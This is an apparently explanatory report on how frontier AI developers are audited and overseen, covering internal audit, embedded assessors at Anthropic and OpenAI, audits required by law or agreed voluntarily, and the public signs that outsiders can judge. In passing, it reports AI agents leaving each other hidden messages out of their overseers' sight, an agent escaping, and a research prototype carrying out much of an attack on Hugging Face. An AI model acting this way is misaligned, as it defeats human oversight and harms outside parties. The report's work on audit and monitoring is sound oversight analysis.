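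Finally, someone must track each fix until the red team has repeated its attack and the attack has failed. The builders should not be able to close a finding on their own, and managers should not be able to cancel the retest because they expect it to go badly.

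## Who checks that the arrangement works?

A rule that managers may not cancel a red team's retest does little good if nobody checks whether they obey it. The same applies to a promise to pause a run after a serious alarm, or to give a safety team a share of the computing power. Internal auditors can check these commitments, and embedded assessors, regulators and the public can check some of them from outside.

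### Internal audit

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) reserves the term "internal audit" for the third line of the three lines model, a team that is independent of senior management and reports to the board, usually through an audit committee. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team reviews the company's safety arguments from inside, but there is no public sign that it reports to the board, so it is an internal audit only in the looser sense of a review that a company carries out on itself.

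Suppose a developer requires staff to pause a run within 30 minutes of a severe alert. An auditor could pick 40 alerts at random from the past quarter and compare the time of each alert with the time the run stopped. If staff paused 33 runs in time, she would find out who let the other seven continue and tell the board. She would need the logs and the right to question people, but little knowledge of how the model works. Even if staff had paused all 40 runs in time, that would not prove that they always follow the rule, because a failure rate of up to about 7% could still produce a clean sample of that size.

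Schuett expects that auditors could identify practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. Such a contact might have helped an OpenAI engineer who saw agents leaving each other messages but could not interest her manager. An auditor outside the chain of command could have asked for the incident records and noticed that other teams had seen the same thing.

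He also gives three limits. Audits slow research, because researchers must stop to explain their work and produce evidence. Senior managers may capture the auditors, especially if the chief executive decides the auditors' pay or the auditors hope for a job in management. Finally, the benefits depend on people who can recognise ineffective practices. An auditor who doesn't understand test environments might confirm that someone had signed the form saying an environment was sealed without asking how that person knew.

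Studies in other industries have linked internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. But well-run companies may simply be more likely to have good auditors, and the surveys of CISOs' reporting lines are open to the same doubt. Schuett calls internal audit an "obvious first step" that might not be sufficient.

#### Four choices

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) set out four practical choices for carrying out the proposal, beginning with what the auditors should examine.

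| Level | What auditors examine | How fast the result goes out of date | Cost | Friction with releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether capability tests reflect real behaviour and classifiers block harmful answers | Fast | High | High |
| System | Access controls, logs, monitoring, protection of weights, incident response | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Decision rights, escalation, launch gates, board oversight | Slowly | Low | Low |

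Outside organisations already test developers' models, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone checks company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks. Developers therefore seem to neglect the cheapest kind of audit most. The 2026 incidents were largely failures of systems and governance, since the test environments were open and the warnings did not reach people who would act. However, governance audits might go out of date faster than the table suggests. Gomez and colleagues assume that companies rarely change their governance structures, but OpenAI rearranged its safety teams at least twice in 2026.

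The second choice is whether to use in-house or outside auditors. In-house auditors keep secrets inside the company, while an outside firm may be more independent. Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible arrangement is a permanent chief audit executive who hires outside specialists and controls which sensitive material each of them sees.

Developers must also decide how often to audit. Audits can range from yearly to continuous, with special reviews when something goes wrong. In late 2025 major models were appearing about every 110 days, or roughly three a year, so an annual audit would cover at most one in three before release. More frequent audits take more of the researchers' time. A developer could review its decision rights once a year, its monitoring every quarter and its most dangerous models individually.

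The last choice is what the auditors may see. Organisation charts and written policies are easy to hand over, but internal reports and control designs reveal more, and interviews, incident records, logs and code reveal the most. At OpenAI, a review of the written procedures might have found nothing wrong with incident response in June, but the incident record would have shown the advice to let the suspicious run continue. Technical access also gives a spy or careless auditor more to leak, so Gomez and colleagues suggest granting it in tiers, for limited periods or in a closed room.

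#### Which developers have one?

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly have internal audit teams, because these are standard at listed companies. It is unclear whether those teams examine dangerous capabilities and launch decisions, or only accounts and ordinary operations. There is no public confirmation that OpenAI or Anthropic has an internal audit team covering safety. Both were preparing to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026, which will probably require stronger financial controls, but an audit team built for that purpose could easily leave model safety to the researchers.

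### Anthropic's pledge and METR's assessment

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. In it, he committed Anthropic to accepting embedded outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

The best evidence of what such access might achieve at Anthropic comes from work METR had already begun on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Over 11 weeks, METR reviewed test scores for unreleased models, computing and staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the tests.

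Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and in return METR could disclose that it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on what was missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that this made the conclusions harder to check. He argued in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. That safety concern is reasonable, but withholding the evidence also suits Anthropic commercially, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered. Someone with no stake, such as a regulator, could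 settle the matter by reading the unredacted version.

METR could still contradict its host, Anthropic, in public. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey had too small a sample and its questions were too coarse. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August edition, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also thought the public version understated how much research was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

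These are strong signs of independence. METR also does not accept payment for such work, though developers give it access and free use of their models. But both reviews appeared about three months after the reports they examined, nearly the usual interval between major models, so they could more easily improve the next report than affect a launch.

McCandlish said this assessment was separate from the embedded evaluators promised in the September pledge. It is unclear who those evaluators will be or what terms they will work under.

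### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI had given outside testers less freedom earlier in the year. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's account before it was published.

From 21 July to 11 August, two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, each placed one researcher inside OpenAI to attack its monitoring system. The two researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the testers could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The testers found several weaknesses. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had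 not verified the repairs, so a good red team would still treat those findings as open.

Outsiders also had little time to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three researchers spent a total of six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a person's.

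On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models; Transluce, which evaluates models' behaviour; and Goodfire, which makes tools for examining what happens inside a model. The table combines the announcements by OpenAI and the assessors.

| Assessor and task | What it may see | Whom it may talk to | What it may publish |
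|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research: whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | Employees OpenAI has approved; it can ask for others | Two reports, after redactions |
| METR: misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Unclear | Findings, after redactions; detailed terms unclear |
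| Transluce: the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety cases | Researchers OpenAI has approved | A report on released models only, after redactions |
| Goodfire: monitoring and debugging of training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Unclear | Lessons and findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

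Apollo's team of six will stay for four months. thezvi quotes its publication rules, which make it hard to use what employees say in conversation. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week in October. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

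Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of an assessor's terms. Transluce's staff will work for six weeks from early December, and OpenAI must approve each of them. They can ask for more access as they go, and the report will list what they requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly.

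The committee, whose directors can halt a release, will receive Transluce's findings without redactions. This partly makes up for the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. The ban left an obvious gap in public knowledge after a research prototype had carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. It is less certain whether the directors have the time and staff to follow up on the findings.

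Goodfire's role is closer to a specialist contractor's. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes Goodfire's researchers analysing models during training to help with debugging and alignment. This work may well make the models safer, but people who help repair a system are poorly placed to judge it independently afterwards.

#### What the critics want

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack. She wanted interviews because employees can point out what outsiders have missed.

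The missing messages matter because of how the summer's failures happened. The OpenAI team that saw the agents' message board in May didn't understand it, so they would have had no reason to mention it in a safety case or an arranged interview. But they might have joked about it in a chat, and an assessor searching for words such as "weird" or "agents talking" could have found the joke.

In October, METR recommended that assessors ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the first alignment assessment would cover less than METR had proposed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, still depended on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

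thezvi makes an objection that bears more directly on how a company organises its teams, which is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo may learn that a monitor can detect deception without learning whether managers ignore its alerts. An internal auditor would start with the second problem.

Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Their dispute with the company is a reason to treat their criticism with some caution. But the dismissals, justified or not, may make current employees more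 guarded with the assessors.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not already approved, and could seek official statements about things they learned informally. Transluce, which calls its own access "not comparable" to an employee's, hopes to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment.

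Some limits on assessors are reasonable. AI companies worry that assessors might carry secrets to a rival, and Slack contains private conversations that have nothing to do with safety. Publishing an exploitable flaw immediately would also be unwise. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix findings before publication, which is normal in security if there is a deadline. But OpenAI decides most of the exceptions. It could let assessors search messages about particular incidents under supervision, without giving each of them a full employee account, and let the Safety and Security Committee decide disputed requests.

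### Audits under law and by agreement

Embedded assessments depend on a company's invitation, which it can decline to renew. Illinois has turned to legislation, and its SB 315 deals with annual audits of AI developers. A legal duty has an advantage over a voluntary arrangement because the company cannot drop it after an unwelcome result.

How much an annual audit reveals depends on its terms. An auditor who only compares a company's published framework with the law would learn little about how the company behaves, while one who can read incident records might find that staff had ignored an alert. Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters, as does whether a regulator sees the full report. Even a thorough annual audit would find most problems late. OpenAI's agents used their first message board from May to early July 2026, so an auditor arriving the following January would have had to find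 it in old records, after the attack.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, is a voluntary agreement between President Trump and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported at the time that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These could reinforce one another, because the auditor would check the controls and report problems to directors, who could order fixes. But a company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty.

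OpenAI connects its November programme to the accord, where it says it agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls". The programme partly fits that description, because METR and Apollo will examine monitoring and other safeguards. But the four organisations OpenAI chose are not auditors in the strict sense, since an auditor measures a company against a set standard and doesn't negotiate each subject with the company. The four also have different terms, which will make it hard to compare their results or hold the next company to the same level of access.

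### What outsiders can judge

People without access can at least read what companies promise. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 comparison of twelve companies, scored their frameworks on how they identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. The governance criteria include whether the company names risk owners, has an audit function independent of management and gives a board committee oversight of risk. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, because much of what the assessors looked for was missing from all twelve frameworks.

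Low scores are fairly good evidence of missing commitments, because companies have a strong incentive to publish any good arrangements they have. High scores would be weaker evidence of good practice, because a framework can earn credit for a board committee even if nobody tells the committee about an escaped agent. The individual scores are also out of date, because Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and OpenAI began rewriting its own in August.

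Surveys can fill some gaps by asking companies about what they have not published. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, asked about outside testing before release. OpenAI answered that it included testers' findings in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, "where possible and relevant". The answer is useful mainly for showing how much discretion the company kept.

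Other public signs, such as headcount, are easier to measure but harder to interpret. A developer that doubled its safety staff from 50 to 100 while growing from 500 employees to 2,000 would have cut their share of the workforce from 10% to 5%. Both the number and the share depend on who counts as safety staff. Anthropic's borrowed engineers would not appear in a list of permanent jobs, and a researcher who trains a model to follow instructions may be improving the product as much as its safety.

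The safety teams' share of the budget is also hard to define. Their share of computing power would be more informative, because researchers cannot test large models without it, and a budget spent largely on salaries may hide a shortage. The figure should be what a team used in the past quarter, since OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a generous share and apparently gave it very little.

Turnover attracts more attention than it deserves. Imagine a safety team of 20 people in an industry where each employee has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year. The team would lose three on average, but it would lose five or more about 17% of the time through ordinary chance. Among six such teams at different developers, the probability that at least one would lose five or more is

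1 − 0.83⁶ ≈ 0.67

A reader following six developers should therefore expect a story about an exodus in most years, even if nothing is wrong. The calculation assumes that people leave independently, but friends often leave together to start a company, which makes large clusters even more common. What departing employees say about specific decisions is better evidence than how many leave.

Published findings are the most useful of these signs, though a long list may mean either that a model is unsafe or that its developer looked hard for problems. Findings that embarrass the company deserve more weight, especially if it also explains what it changed. Anthropic allowed METR to say that the company's public report understated how much its research had accelerated, which a developer interested only in appearances would have tried to prevent. A finding that delayed a profitable model would be even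 stronger evidence.

A company can disclose a good deal about a safety team's authority without revealing how its models work. Zico Kolter did so when he testified that OpenAI's committee had formally requested two delays. Specific, dated answers to the following questions would be much better evidence than an organisation chart:

- When did someone responsible for safety last stop a run or launch that the head of research wanted to continue?
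- Who decides that person's pay, and who can remove her?
- How much computing power did the safety teams ask for last quarter, and how much did they use?
- How many serious findings are past their deadline, and which executive accepted each one?
- Does the board's safety committee have its own staff, and can it see reports before management edits them?
- Which requests for access did the company refuse its outside assessors, and who made the final decision?
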